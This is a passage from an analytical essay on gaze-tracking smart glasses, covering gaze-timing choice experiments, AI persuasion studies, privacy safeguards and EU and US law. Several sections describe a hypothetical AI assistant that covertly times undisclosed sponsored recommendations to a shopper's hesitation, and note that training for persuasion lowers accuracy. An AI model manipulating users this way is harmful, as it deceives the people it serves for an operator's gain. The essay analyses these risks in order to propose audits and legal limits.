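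The 39 participants rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices each. The best fit had a θ of 0.3 and a *d* of 0.0002. Suppose someone rates both snacks at 5. Looking left for half a second then moves the total by 500 × 0.0002 × (5 − 1.5), or 0.35, about a third of the way to choosing the left snack. Over the same half-second, noise typically moves the total by about 0.45 in either direction. So gaze affects an evenly balanced choice, but chance often has a larger effect.

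Now suppose the left snack rates 2 and the right one 8. While the person looks left, the term in brackets is 2 − 2.4, which is negative, so the total still drifts towards the right snack. According to the model, gaze can therefore change the choice when the ratings are close, but will rarely reverse a clear preference.

The model also predicts that people will tend to choose whichever snack they looked at last, unless it is much worse, and whichever they looked at for longer overall. Both patterns appeared in the data. They don't prove that looking influences choosing, because someone who has already decided may look at the chosen snack while pressing the button. Experiments that control when people are prompted to choose are better evidence. In the model, a well-timed prompt stops the running total while it is moving towards the target.

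Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that the model also fitted data from people judging which of two lines was closer to an angle they had memorised. The fitted θ was similar, at 0.36. In a second experiment, they shifted people's judgements towards a target line by showing it slightly before the other one and timing the prompt to people's gaze. They left out the 24% of trials that timed out, but report that this did not change the pattern of results.

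Falandays and Spivey ran the moral experiment on a simulated chooser based on this model. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021) published a larger rerun in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*. With every trial included, the simulated chooser picked the target 56.1% of the time when the options were equally attractive and 52.0% when one was four times as attractive as the other. The students picked the target 52.3% of the time on the balanced moral questions and 49% on the fillers. The model reproduces the direction of the effect but overstates its size, though nobody had adjusted its settings to fit these students.

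With timed-out trials excluded, the simulated figures were 80% for balanced choices and 89% for lopsided ones. Excluding those trials therefore made lopsided choices look the easiest to sway, although they were the hardest.

### The critics' own experiment

Eight years after their critique, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) reported an effect in an analysis that included every trial. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, they gave students repeated choices between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. After each choice, the computer made the chosen option slightly worse and the other slightly better, so the offers moved toward the point where the student could hardly decide between them.

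Each student went through two such series. In the first, the prompt appeared once the student had looked at the safe option for 750 milliseconds and the risky one for 250. In the second, the two times were reversed. If timing made no difference, both series should have ended at about the same place. On average, students valued a certain 100 points as much as a 50% chance of 283 points in the first series and of 266 points in the second. They would accept a prize about 6% smaller when the prompt came after they had looked longer at the gamble.

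The result comes from two experiments with 217 students, 208 of whom remained in the analysis. In the second experiment, the researchers picked one of each student's choices at random and played it for real money, so the students had a reason to take every choice seriously.

Such prompts could work by cutting people off before they have read the second option. In the moral experiments, 250 milliseconds might be a single fixation, which leaves little time to weigh an answer. Le Pelley and Newell guarded against this by showing each chance of winning as a fully or half coloured circle, which students could take in at a glance. They also included easy choices, and students took the clearly better option in more than 95% of them. The students had evidently read both offers, so the prompt seems to have affected how they weighed them.

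Where someone looks last appears to matter more than how long they look. When the question appeared, students were looking at the target in about 88% of trials, even though they had spent less total time on it than on the other option (roughly 0.75 seconds against 0.93). This makes it easier for an assistant in a pair of glasses to influence a choice, because it only has to detect when the wearer is looking at a product, not keep their attention there.

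Le Pelley and Newell did not repeat the moral questions, so that part of the dispute remains open. But the two sides now agree that timing can change some close decisions, and the shopper's choice between two bottles of olive oil is more like the gamble than a moral question about murder.

### Controlling what people see

A display can also influence where people look. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes a 2003 experiment in which Shimojo and colleagues made people turn their eyes towards one of two faces more often than the other. This shifted preferences towards that face by about 10%. Showing one face for longer without making people move their eyes had no such effect.

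Ghaffari and Fiedler used a related method in *The Power of Attention* (2018) to avoid the problem of missing trials. They showed 100 people the two answers to each question one at a time, following the rhythm of an earlier participant's eye movements. For moral questions, people chose the same answer as that participant 53% of the time. For questions about making a sacrifice to help others, such as carrying a stranger's shopping, the method had no effect. Overall, guiding people's attention changed 1.19% of choices.

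Bhatnagar and Orquin pooled experiments of all these kinds in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022). When researchers controlled how long people saw each option, people chose the one shown longer 54.1% of the time. When researchers controlled which option people looked at last, people chose that option 53.2% of the time. For the option looked at first, the figure was 50.7%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Correcting for unpublished experiments that found no effect lowered these figures slightly.

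Attention therefore has a real but small effect on close choices, around three or four percentage points. An operator could still make money from it. Suppose an assistant times its question so that 53% of undecided shoppers take the $14 oil instead of 50%. Over a million such choices, 30,000 more shoppers would choose the $14 oil and total spending would rise by $180,000, at almost no cost to the operator. Hardly any shopper could tell that the timing had affected her.

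### From a chin rest to a supermarket

Falandays and colleagues give an everyday example of the same effect. A woman who has given up veal is deciding between veal and chicken when the waiter happens to arrive. She is looking at the veal at that moment and orders it, though two seconds later she might have ordered the chicken. An assistant with eye cameras could instead time its question to suit its operator.

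I doubt the laboratory figures would carry over to a shop unchanged. In the experiment, the computer removed both options and prompted participants to answer quickly, whereas a shopper can ignore her assistant and keep reading labels. Shops also offer more than two products, and many shoppers already have a favourite.

Gaze was also easier to track in the laboratory. Pärnamets and colleagues' eye tracker had an average error below half a degree, and Le Pelley and Newell kept students' heads still with a chin rest and placed the two options 33 degrees apart. The Aria glasses that Zhang and colleagues tested had a median error of 3.5 degrees, which is about 6 centimetres at a distance of one metre. With an error that large, an assistant would sometimes speak while the wearer was looking at the competitor's bottle on a crowded shelf, and so help to sell that one.

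On the other hand, an assistant can hold a conversation as well as choose when to act, and it may have a lot of information about the person it is talking to.

### How much it helps to know the person

Two large studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether personal information makes an AI more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the US hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants had 81% higher odds of moving towards its view than participants who debated a human without the information had of moving towards the human's. If the human had a 50% chance of persuading someone, GPT-4's chance would be about 64%. Without the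 personal information, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over humans.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. Training a model to be persuasive made more difference, making it up to 51% more persuasive, while instructing it to use a good strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked particularly well, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

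I would give more weight to the second study. It is about 85 times larger, and it compared personalised AI with the same kind of AI without personal information, whereas Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compares a personalised AI with a human. In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, Hackenburg and Helen Margetts also found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to 8,587 people were not more persuasive than its untailored ones by a statistically significant margin.

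This offers little reassurance about AI glasses. If an AI can persuade people while knowing almost nothing about them, keeping personal data from an assistant removes only a small part of its power. A person's age or political party is also weak evidence of what would convince them today, whereas gaze and video can show what interests them at that moment. If a shopper keeps turning a bottle round to find out where the oil comes from, the assistant can tell which subject to raise, which it couldn't learn from a profile of her age and income.

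Neither study shows whether that live information makes a sales pitch work better, because both were about political or social opinions and took place in text. People may be easier to sway about olive oil than about immigration because they care less, but they can also check a price on the shelf more easily than a claim about public policy.

### Virtual people and copied movements

In a headset, an AI agent can have a body and use the wearer's own movements to influence them, which it can't do through text. Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee tested this in *Digital Chameleons* (2005). People in virtual reality listened to a computer-controlled character argue for a policy. For some, the character copied their head movements four seconds late, while for others it repeated movements recorded from someone else. The character was more persuasive and made a better impression when it copied the listener,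 and people generally didn't notice the copying.

A headset needs only its motion sensor to copy a user's head movements, but the effect of copying may not be reliable. Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton (2016) had virtual characters copy people's head and body movements after a delay of one or three seconds. In their first study, 50 people felt more rapport with characters that copied them. In a second, preregistered study, 40 people showed no increase in rapport or trust. Neither study measured persuasion, so they do not directly contradict Bailenson and Yee, but greater liking was the most obvious explanation for the earlier result.

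Augmented reality can change how people behave in a real room. In *Social Interaction in Augmented Reality* (2019), Mark Roman Miller, Bailenson and colleagues had people wearing a headset meet a virtual person sitting on one of two real chairs, then asked them to take a seat. Nobody who kept the headset on chose the virtual person's chair. Most of those who took it off before choosing also avoided that chair, although they could see it was empty.

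This makes Rosenberg's simulated couple in the coffeehouse a little more plausible, because people followed a social rule towards someone they knew was not there. But choosing a chair is very different from buying a car. People give up nothing by avoiding an occupied chair when there is another beside it, and these participants had no reason to suspect the virtual person's motives.

### The experiment that would settle it

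None of these experiments gave an AI assistant both live gaze data and the task of changing what people chose. Danry and colleagues' reading assistant used gaze to explain a text. AiGet's makers used gaze to inform people, not to sell to them, though a few wearers bought something different as a result. The case that gaze-aware assistants can steer purchases therefore rests on combining separate findings: that timing slightly shifts close choices, that conversation with an AI can change opinions, and that glasses can detect some of what a wearer is considering.

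The combined effect could be larger than any of its parts, because an assistant could save its best argument for when the wearer is evenly split between options. It could also be smaller, because a spoken remark takes several seconds, during which the wearer's eyes may move on, and because a wearer who hears a pitch every time she hesitates may start to distrust the assistant.

A researcher could test whether gaze data can change what people choose by giving three groups of shoppers the same eye-tracking glasses. The assistant would stay silent for the first group, recommend a product to the second at a random moment, and recommend it to the third just as the shopper looked at it. The difference in how often the second and third groups chose that product would be the effect of timing the recommendation to the shopper's gaze.

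The difficulty is getting a large enough sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52% with the usual statistical test, the researcher would need about 9,800 independent choices in each of those two groups. Le Pelley and Newell's two experiments had 217 people. An operator with a million wearers, of whom one in a hundred faced a suitable choice each day, could collect enough data in two days, and could run the test without anyone outside the company knowing.

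## Technical limits on what is sensed, kept and shared

An operator could not run such a test on gaze data it never received. Most technical safeguards therefore block or blur the signal somewhere between the wearer's eye and a company's computers. Whether they refute the fourth premise, that existing safeguards do not prevent misuse, depends on which company they keep the signal from.

### Leaving a signal uncollected

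The surest protection is to leave out the sensor. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have no eye cameras, so they record no gaze measurements that could be misused, although software can roughly estimate the wearer's gaze from the outward-facing video. Users can also cover a device's eye cameras, or wear different shoes to disguise how they walk. Ibragimov and colleagues found 50 papers on defending movement data, and just 3 of them dealt with physical measures like these. Yet only physical measures protect against the device's maker, which otherwise gets the data before any software can alter it.

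Covering a headset's eye cameras also stops it from following a glance through a menu, and moving unnaturally is tiring. Ibragimov and colleagues add that the headset's maker is at least an identifiable company with legal duties and a reputation, unlike a stranger who downloads a recording. Those duties and that reputation may deter misuse, but only if somebody can find out about it.

The device can also process a signal without sending it anywhere. Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025) states that the eye and hand measurements the Vision Pro takes during setup stay on the headset. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Overview of Vision Pro's Privacy and Security Features* (2024) reports that data on where people look before they interact with something also stays there.

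Processing data on the device reduces performance only a little when the task is finding a pupil. The loss is greater when the task is answering questions about a kitchen, because small models did much worse than large ones at naming a wearer's goal, and the large ones run on servers. Google's hardened environment for such work, Private AI Compute, had not reached the company's glasses by November 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*.

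Processing on the device determines only where the inference happens. A pair of glasses could detect that a shopper is wavering between two olive oils, pick a sponsored remark from a list it downloaded that morning, and read it to her without sending any gaze measurements off the device.

### Telling apps only what the wearer selects

On the Vision Pro, the operating system detects which button the wearer is looking at. When the wearer taps finger and thumb together, the app receives the button press but no information about what else the wearer looked at. Apple's reason, quoted in AppleInsider, is that what people look at, and for how long, "may reveal our thought process".

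Suppose someone browses a virtual shop for a minute, making three fixations a second and tapping five times. An app with full access to gaze would receive about 180 fixations, while an app on the Vision Pro would receive only the five taps. If she kept looking back at the $14 oil before buying the $8 one, the Vision Pro app would receive only the purchase. It also couldn't wait until she was looking at the more expensive bottle and then ask her to choose, as the experimenters did with moral questions. Apple's design is therefore a defence against gaze-contingent steering by outside apps, but an incomplete one, because an app can get wearers to reveal their interest by tapping, for example by hiding each price until they open the product's page.

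Other headsets are more generous to apps, as a comparison by Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *EyeSpy*, shows.

| Headset | Gaze data that apps can receive |
|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | None, only selections |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | Coarse or fine, depending on the permission |
| Meta Quest Pro | Raw |
| Varjo XR-4 | Raw |

Tech Policy Press' *where you look is personal* pointed out that Apple's rule was not the industry standard, and that companies were interested in using eye tracking to monitor attention and to advertise. Where an app can ask for gaze data, only the app maker's promises protect the wearer after they agree. *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2024) cites a study of 140 popular virtual-reality apps in which 70% of data transmissions did not match the app's privacy policy.

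Refusing access to the eye tracker does not fully protect gaze information either. Maynard and colleagues recovered information about where people were looking despite restricted access to the tracker.

### Labels, averages and coarser recordings

A device could give an app the name of the object someone looked at instead of the coordinates of the gaze. An entry such as "oat milk, 0.8 seconds" leaves out the fine detail of eye movement that software uses to recognize people, but it does little to protect their intentions. Three entries reading "oat milk, almond milk, oat milk" show the wearer's indecision more plainly than hundreds of coordinates would. A vaguer label, "milk", would hide this, but the assistant could no longer answer "Is this one any good in coffee?"

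Lowering the resolution of gaze data in space and time also made people harder to identify in earlier work described in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025). However, Maynard and colleagues warn that even gaze data with few measurements per second can support guesses about mental effort and preferences.

Averaging gaze data over many people does not in itself guarantee anyone's privacy, as *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data* (2019) shows for heat maps that combine people's gaze. Suppose a shop publishes that 20 customers looked at a bottle for 3 seconds on average, or 60 seconds in total. Anyone who knows that 19 of them account for 48 seconds can work out that the remaining customer looked for 12.

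### Hiding one person in a crowd

Differential privacy is a way to prevent that subtraction by adding random noise, with a formula for how much the noise hides. Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, applied it to gaze. A procedure *M*, which adds noise to a database and releases a result, is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

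for every set of possible results *S* and every two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record. The number ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy the procedure gives up. If ε is 0, the results are equally likely whatever that person did. If ε is 0.1, changing one record can make a result at most about 11% likelier.

Suppose a headset maker wants to know how many wearers looked at a safety warning. Each headset reports the truth 75% of the time and the opposite 25% of the time. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from a wearer who looked as from one who didn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. One wearer's "yes" is only weak evidence that she looked.

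The maker can still estimate how many wearers looked. If a share *f* of them did, the expected share of "yes" reports is 0.25 + 0.5*f*. When 40% of 10,000 headsets report "yes", the estimate of *f* is 30%, with a typical error of about one percentage point. With 100 headsets, the typical error would be about ten points, so the method needs many wearers. If an assistant applied the same noise to whether its own wearer had looked at the oven, it would be wrong a quarter of the time and would have no other wearers' data to correct the mistake.

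Repetition weakens the protection because the values of ε add up. If Ana's headset reports on the same fact 11 times, with fresh noise each time, the total ε rises to about 12, and someone who goes with the majority of the reports will be right about 97% of the time.

Gaze recordings are full of such repetition, since a person who is looking at a bottle now was probably looking at it a fiftieth of a second ago. *Privacy-preserving Scanpath Comparison for Pervasive Eye Tracking* (2024) lists these correlations over time as a weakness of the standard methods. Steil and colleagues similarly conclude that an attacker could easily smooth away noise added to raw gaze data, so they recommend adding it to summary measures instead, such as how long fixations last.

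### What the noise costs and what it leaves

Steil and colleagues tested this on 20 people who read a comic, a newspaper and a textbook in a headset, for about ten minutes each. They calculated 52 measures of eye movement and added noise to them. They then used one program to predict which kind of document someone was reading (chance level 33%) and another to predict who the reader was (chance level 5%).

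With ε at 40, the program that identifies readers was still right half the time. With ε at 15, it was right only 6.4% of the time, while the program that identifies documents was still right about 70% of the time. Both were trained on data without noise. When the document program was trained on noisy data instead, it was right about 55% of the time with ε at 15.

The formula guarantees very little privacy here, even though the trade-off looks good. With ε at 15, one person's record can make a result more than three million times more likely. The low recognition rate is therefore evidence about only one attacker, who had not trained on noisy data. According to Ibragimov and colleagues, attackers who know about a defence and adapt to it consistently do better. Of the 50 defence papers they reviewed, 26 tested only attackers who knew nothing about the defence, and 5 tested both kinds.

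The experiment also protected identity rather than intentions. The noise hid who was reading but preserved information about what they were reading, which would interest an advertiser. Most research has the same focus. Of the 50 papers in Ibragimov and colleagues' review, 42 protect against recognition, 8 protect behaviour, intentions or preferences, and 1 protects mental states.

*Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2025) describes a newer, more sophisticated way to add noise. The method uses a neural network to compress a short stretch of gaze into 32 numbers, adds noise to those numbers, and then uses the network to rebuild a realistic recording from them. Aziz and Komogortsev report a large drop in identification with little loss of usefulness. One of their measures of usefulness is how well a program can predict where the eye will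 be 60 milliseconds later, so the method succeeds partly by keeping gaze predictable.

Real devices leave less room for added noise than laboratory trackers do. The survey *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023) notes that an eye tracker's readings may already be noisy.

### One protected signal among several

In a 2024 paper, Aziz and Komogortsev measured what happens when a device protects gaze data but not data on other movements. They used recordings of 38 people exploring virtual scenes. To protect gaze data, they replaced each measurement with a weighted average of the previous 1.2 seconds. To protect head and hand data, they added noise that disguised height and arm span.

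| Data available to the recognition software | People identified, % |
|---|---|
| Gaze, unprotected | 62.5 |
| Gaze, protected | 10.0 |
| Protected gaze, unprotected head and hands | 72.5 |
| Gaze, head and hands, all protected | 40.8 |
| Gaze, head and hands, all unprotected | 75.0 |

Smoothing worked very well on gaze alone, and may even have worked perfectly. The software was right 10% of the time, and the paper puts chance level at 2.6%, or 1 in 38. However, the researchers tested about a quarter of the people at a time, and if the software had to choose only among those nine or ten, guessing would also be right about 10% of the time. Once unprotected head and hand data were available, smoothing the gaze made almost no difference. The samples are small and the individual percentages could easily be off by ten points, but an error of that size can't explain the jump from 10% to 72.5%.

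The smoothing makes it harder for an assistant to react quickly. If the average gives the most weight to the newest measurements, it lags behind the eyes by about 0.4 seconds, which is most of the half-second by which the eyes lead the hand.

Video from a device's outward-facing camera is the signal of intention most likely to remain unprotected. The device could disguise a wearer's gaze completely and still film her hand closing around a carton of oat milk.

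### Google's glasses

Google's first glasses with Gemini go on sale on 10 December 2026. The company announced their safeguards a month earlier in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026). A light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video, and sensors should block the camera if someone covers the light. When the wearer asks Gemini about a scene, the glasses should redact other people's faces before Gemini processes the picture. The redaction doesn't apply to photos and videos that the wearer saves, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*.

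The table sorts these and the other measures that Pogorelec and KSL report by whom they protect.

| Measure | Bystanders | The wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Recording light, with a block on covering it | Can see that someone is filming | No protection |
| Face redaction in requests to Gemini | Gemini does not receive their faces | Conceals little except who is nearby |
| No apps for live-streaming to social media or identifying faces | Protected from such apps | No protection |
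| Microphones aimed at the wearer's voice | Gemini should pick up less of their speech | No protection |
| Encryption | Protected from eavesdroppers | Protected from eavesdroppers, but not from Google |
| Apps must ask before using the camera | Depends on the wearer's answer | Can refuse an app |
| No use of Gemini's camera pictures for advertising or AI training | Protected from these uses | Protected from these uses |

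Most of the list protects bystanders, which is understandable after the complaints about Meta's glasses. Only the last row restricts what Google may do with what it learns about the wearer, and it is the most valuable entry for her. It covers the camera's pictures but may not cover her words, since Kenney (2026), in *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More*, reports that Google uses data from Gemini in general to personalise its services, among other purposes. If a shopper asks which of two oils is better for frying, her intention is clear from the question alone.

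Pogorelec also cautions that the block on covering the light, the face redaction and the aimed microphones are so far only what Google designed the glasses to do, and advises testing them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

### Helping and steering use the same inference

These measures all keep data from someone, such as an app, an eavesdropper or a stranger with a leaked recording. The assistant is different because the wearer wants it to understand her. It has to detect that she is undecided, whether to tell her when she needs to hear it that the $8 oil fits her budget or to recommend the $14 oil for a sponsor. A filter on the sensor data therefore could not prevent the sponsored recommendation without also preventing the budget advice.

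Limiting the data an assistant receives still restricts what its operator can do. An assistant doesn't need pupil size to read a menu aloud, and if it never receives that measurement, it can't use it to look for excitement. But these limits can't exclude what the assistant needs for its job, and a proactive assistant needs information about what the wearer is trying to do.

Wearers seem to care what their eye-tracking data is used for. Steil and colleagues asked 124 people which services they would share this data with. More than 80% would share it for detecting diseases such as Alzheimer's, but a clear majority would not share it with a shopping assistant or a service that detects their interests. The respondents were mostly young, highly educated and technically minded, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. But they objected to particular purposes, and adding noise to the data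 does not control the purpose it is used for.

### Limits on what the assistant does

Proposals to control how inferences are used are much less developed. All 50 defences in Ibragimov and colleagues' review alter or withhold data, and none governs what happens after an inference is made. The review covers only movement data, so engineers may have built such controls elsewhere, but the closest working examples come from reading aids, chatbots and simulations.

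The simplest measure is to show wearers what the assistant inferred. It might say, "You looked back and forth between these, so I thought you were undecided." People need this more for gaze than for most data because they don't consciously control their eye movements and can hardly remember them afterwards, as Steil and colleagues point out. Danry and colleagues' reading assistant came close to this, and readers who saw its analysis of their gaze could spot some of its mistakes.

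Nobody in that study was selling anything, but in a shop an honest explanation would also have to include who was paying. AiGet spoke more than once a minute. At that rate, an explanation with every remark would be too much to listen to, so a summary at the end of the day might work better.

A stronger measure is to separate the part of the system that infers intentions from the part that sells. The selling part would receive the wearer's spoken request, such as for an oil to fry with, but would have no data on her hesitation and no control over when it speaks. This would apply Apple's rule for outside apps within the operator's own system.

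ChatGPT has a partial version of this barrier: OpenAI doesn't share conversations with advertisers, but uses them to choose which advertisements to show. Even a complete separation would fail if the operator rewarded the part that infers intentions for sales during training, because that part could then learn to sell on its own. The barrier has to cover training rewards as well as data.

Outsiders could check an assistant more easily if it logged, for every remark, what it had inferred, how confident it was, whether anyone had paid for the remark and what the wearer did next. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* keeps a chronological log of what the wearer saw and heard, but does not record the assistant's reasons for speaking. One person's log would reveal little about small effects. Detecting a shift of two percentage points takes about 9,800 choices in each of two groups, so someone who faced one suitable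 choice a day would need more than fifty years to provide enough data.

Pooling many wearers' logs solves that problem but creates a central store of people's intentions. Differential privacy suits auditing much better than it suits the assistant itself, because an auditor needs only totals. If each device misreported the wearer's choice a quarter of the time, as in Ana's case, the auditor would need about four times as many choices, or 39,000 per group. An operator with a million wearers could supply them within days. The auditor would still have to trust the operator to log every remark, and no published trial has tested this method with glasses.

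Testing the assistant directly depends less on the operator's honesty. A tester could play it the same recorded shopping trips twice, changing only which oil is sponsored, and count how often its recommendation changes. A second test that kept the sponsor fixed and altered the gaze data would show whether the assistant times its sales remarks for when the shopper hesitates. Each comparison isolates one cause because software can go through the same trip repeatedly, which a human shopper cannot do.

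Williams and Carroll ran a similar test on chatbots, using simulated users. Nobody has published an equivalent test for an assistant with live gaze data. Such a test would measure what the assistant says and when, but not whether its remarks change what people buy. An outside tester would need the operator's permission to feed recordings into the assistant and switch its sponsors.

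## Law, consent and duties owed to the wearer

An outside tester needs the operator's permission, but a regulator can require access. In the EU, national authorities enforce the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, and can open a case on their own initiative or after a complaint. Rules on influence limit how an operator may affect the wearer's choices, and rules on data limit what it may collect, infer, keep and pass on. A company could follow the data rules and still use gaze data to push her to buy something.

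### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned some manipulative systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if a system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique that materially distorts someone's behaviour, or is meant to, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explains each condition. The guidelines don't bind courts, and they recommend reading the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

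An assistant that times an undisclosed sponsor's pitch to a shopper's hesitation probably meets the first condition. One of the Commission's examples of manipulation is an advertising system that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are more likely to buy. Hesitation may not be an emotion, but the secrecy and timing are the same. The manipulation does not have to be intentional, because the Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, unless the behaviour is merely incidental and the provider took proper precautions.

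Distortion is harder to establish because the technique must appreciably impair the wearer's ability to make an informed decision. In the laboratory, gaze-timed prompts shifted close choices by only three or four percentage points, so nearly everyone would have chosen the same product anyway. A regulator would have a better case by focusing on the secrecy. In the Commission's view, people must know how a system might affect their behaviour to make an informed decision, and this wearer does not.

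A case about groceries would probably fail on the harm condition. Suppose the timing makes a wearer 3 percentage points more likely to spend an extra $6, once a day. She loses about $66 a year on average (0.03 × 6 × 365), and a million wearers together lose about $66 million. The Commission allows regulators to consider scale and cumulative effects, but it also requires the effect on each individual to be material and significant. The same assistant would be more likely to be banned if it sold high-interest loans. Article 5(1)(b), a neighbouring ban, covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it has the same harm condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a think tank's series on the bans, describes the overall threshold as high and partly subjective.

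Ordinary consumer law suits the grocery case better because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. A practice need only be likely to lead an average consumer to a purchase she would not otherwise have made, and hiding a commercial purpose can count as misleading her. The secret sponsorship could therefore be unlawful even with only $6 at stake. If the assistant disclosed its sponsor but not the timing, a regulator would have to show that the timing itself misled or pressured her, which would be much harder.

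### Whether an intention counts as an emotion

The AI Act also regulates some inferences directly. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. The Commission lists eye tracking among behavioural biometrics, so software that uses a wearer's gaze to infer what she plans to buy seems to fit the definition. Emotion recognition systems are high-risk under the Act, so their providers have duties on risk management, data and human oversight.

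Nobody has settled what "intentions" includes. The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 18*, gives only emotions as examples, such as happiness and amusement. Read literally, the definition would cover a headset that predicts from a glance which button its wearer is about to press. It would be strange to treat a menu as high-risk, so a court might exclude movement intentions and keep plans that reveal more of a person's mind, such as an intention to resign, though an intention to buy oil falls between these two categories.

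The definition also depends on what data the system uses. The Commission says a system that infers emotions from written text falls outside it, because text is not biometric data. A picture of a shelf presumably isn't biometric data either. In EgoIntrospect, models predicted people's requests about as well without gaze as with it, so an operator that relied on the scene and the wearer's words might fall outside the definition and still learn almost as much.

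For workplaces and schools, the Act goes further and bans systems that infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This time the wording leaves out intentions. The Commission reads the ban as covering both, and the law firm Freshfields takes that as confirmation. Another part of *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the point as unclear, partly on the mistaken basis that Recital 44, which gives the reasons for the ban, does not mention intentions. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44* includes the phrase "emotions or intentions". Still, the omission from the ban itself is a good argument for reading it as covering only emotions. Under that reading, an employer could scan faces for an intention to resign without breaking this particular rule.

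In the Commission's examples, a school may track students' eyes during an online exam to see whether they look at forbidden material, but it may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest or attention. A call centre may monitor its customers' anger but not its employees'. A shopper wearing her own glasses is in the same position as those customers, so this ban doesn't protect her.

The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems were due in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and other systems on the same list, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of such systems, complains that the delay only provided more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

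The Act's transparency duties took effect in August 2026. One requires whoever deploys an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. However, the Commission exempts people who use a system for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties. The operator must therefore tell the wearer if it counts as the deployer, but this rule may give her no right to be told if she counts as the deployer of her own glasses.

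### Data laws built around identity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all data about identifiable people, including gaze records linked to an account. A company needs a lawful basis for using these records, must be fair and open about how it uses them, and must stop using them for direct marketing if the person objects. Stricter rules protect special categories such as health, sexual orientation and biometric data, but biometric data qualifies only when a company uses it to identify someone. The same gaze recording can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but ordinary personal data under the GDPR. This is open to dispute, because the Act's term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's, according to the European Commission's *Recital 14* page.

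A recording can also fall into a special category of personal data because of what it reveals. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even when no prescription is required. An inferred intention to buy such a medicine may well be health data too, unlike an intention to buy olive oil.

Personal data that falls outside the special categories still has some legal protection. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in people's voices, although the authority did not treat the recordings as special-category data.

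American biometric laws also focus on identity. The Illinois law of 2008, which lets people sue companies, covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the iris, retina, hand or face. It doesn't cover a record of where someone's eyes point. An operator already knows who a logged-in wearer is, and wants to learn how she reacts. The lawyer Brittan Heller described this gap in the law in *Watching Androids Dream of Electric Sheep* (2020), and proposed the term "biometric psychography" for bodily data that reveals what people like, dislike and are interested in.

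Several states have since passed laws on neural data, which comes from measuring the nervous system. The laws define neural data differently, in ways that matter for glasses.

| State | What the neural-data law covers | Does it reach gaze? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, when used for identification | Doubtful, and not for intentions alone |
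| California (2025) | The same activity for any purpose, but nothing inferred from non-neural information | Probably not |
| Montana (2025) | Similar activity, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation or movement | No |
| Connecticut (2026) | Activity of the central nervous system only | Probably not |

Nerves control the eyes, but a camera records the resulting movement rather than the nerve activity. Meta's wristband detects electrical signals at the muscles, so it more plausibly measures the peripheral nervous system. California law might therefore give more protection to data about a wearer's deliberate pinch than to data about her involuntary glance, although the glance may reveal more about what she wants.

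California's general privacy law partly fills the gap. It treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences or psychological trends, so people can ask to see them. But it mostly lets people opt out instead of requiring companies to ask first. Congress could override such laws. In June 2026, a coalition of states opposed a federal bill that they said would weaken such laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Consumer Protection* page.

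### Mental privacy

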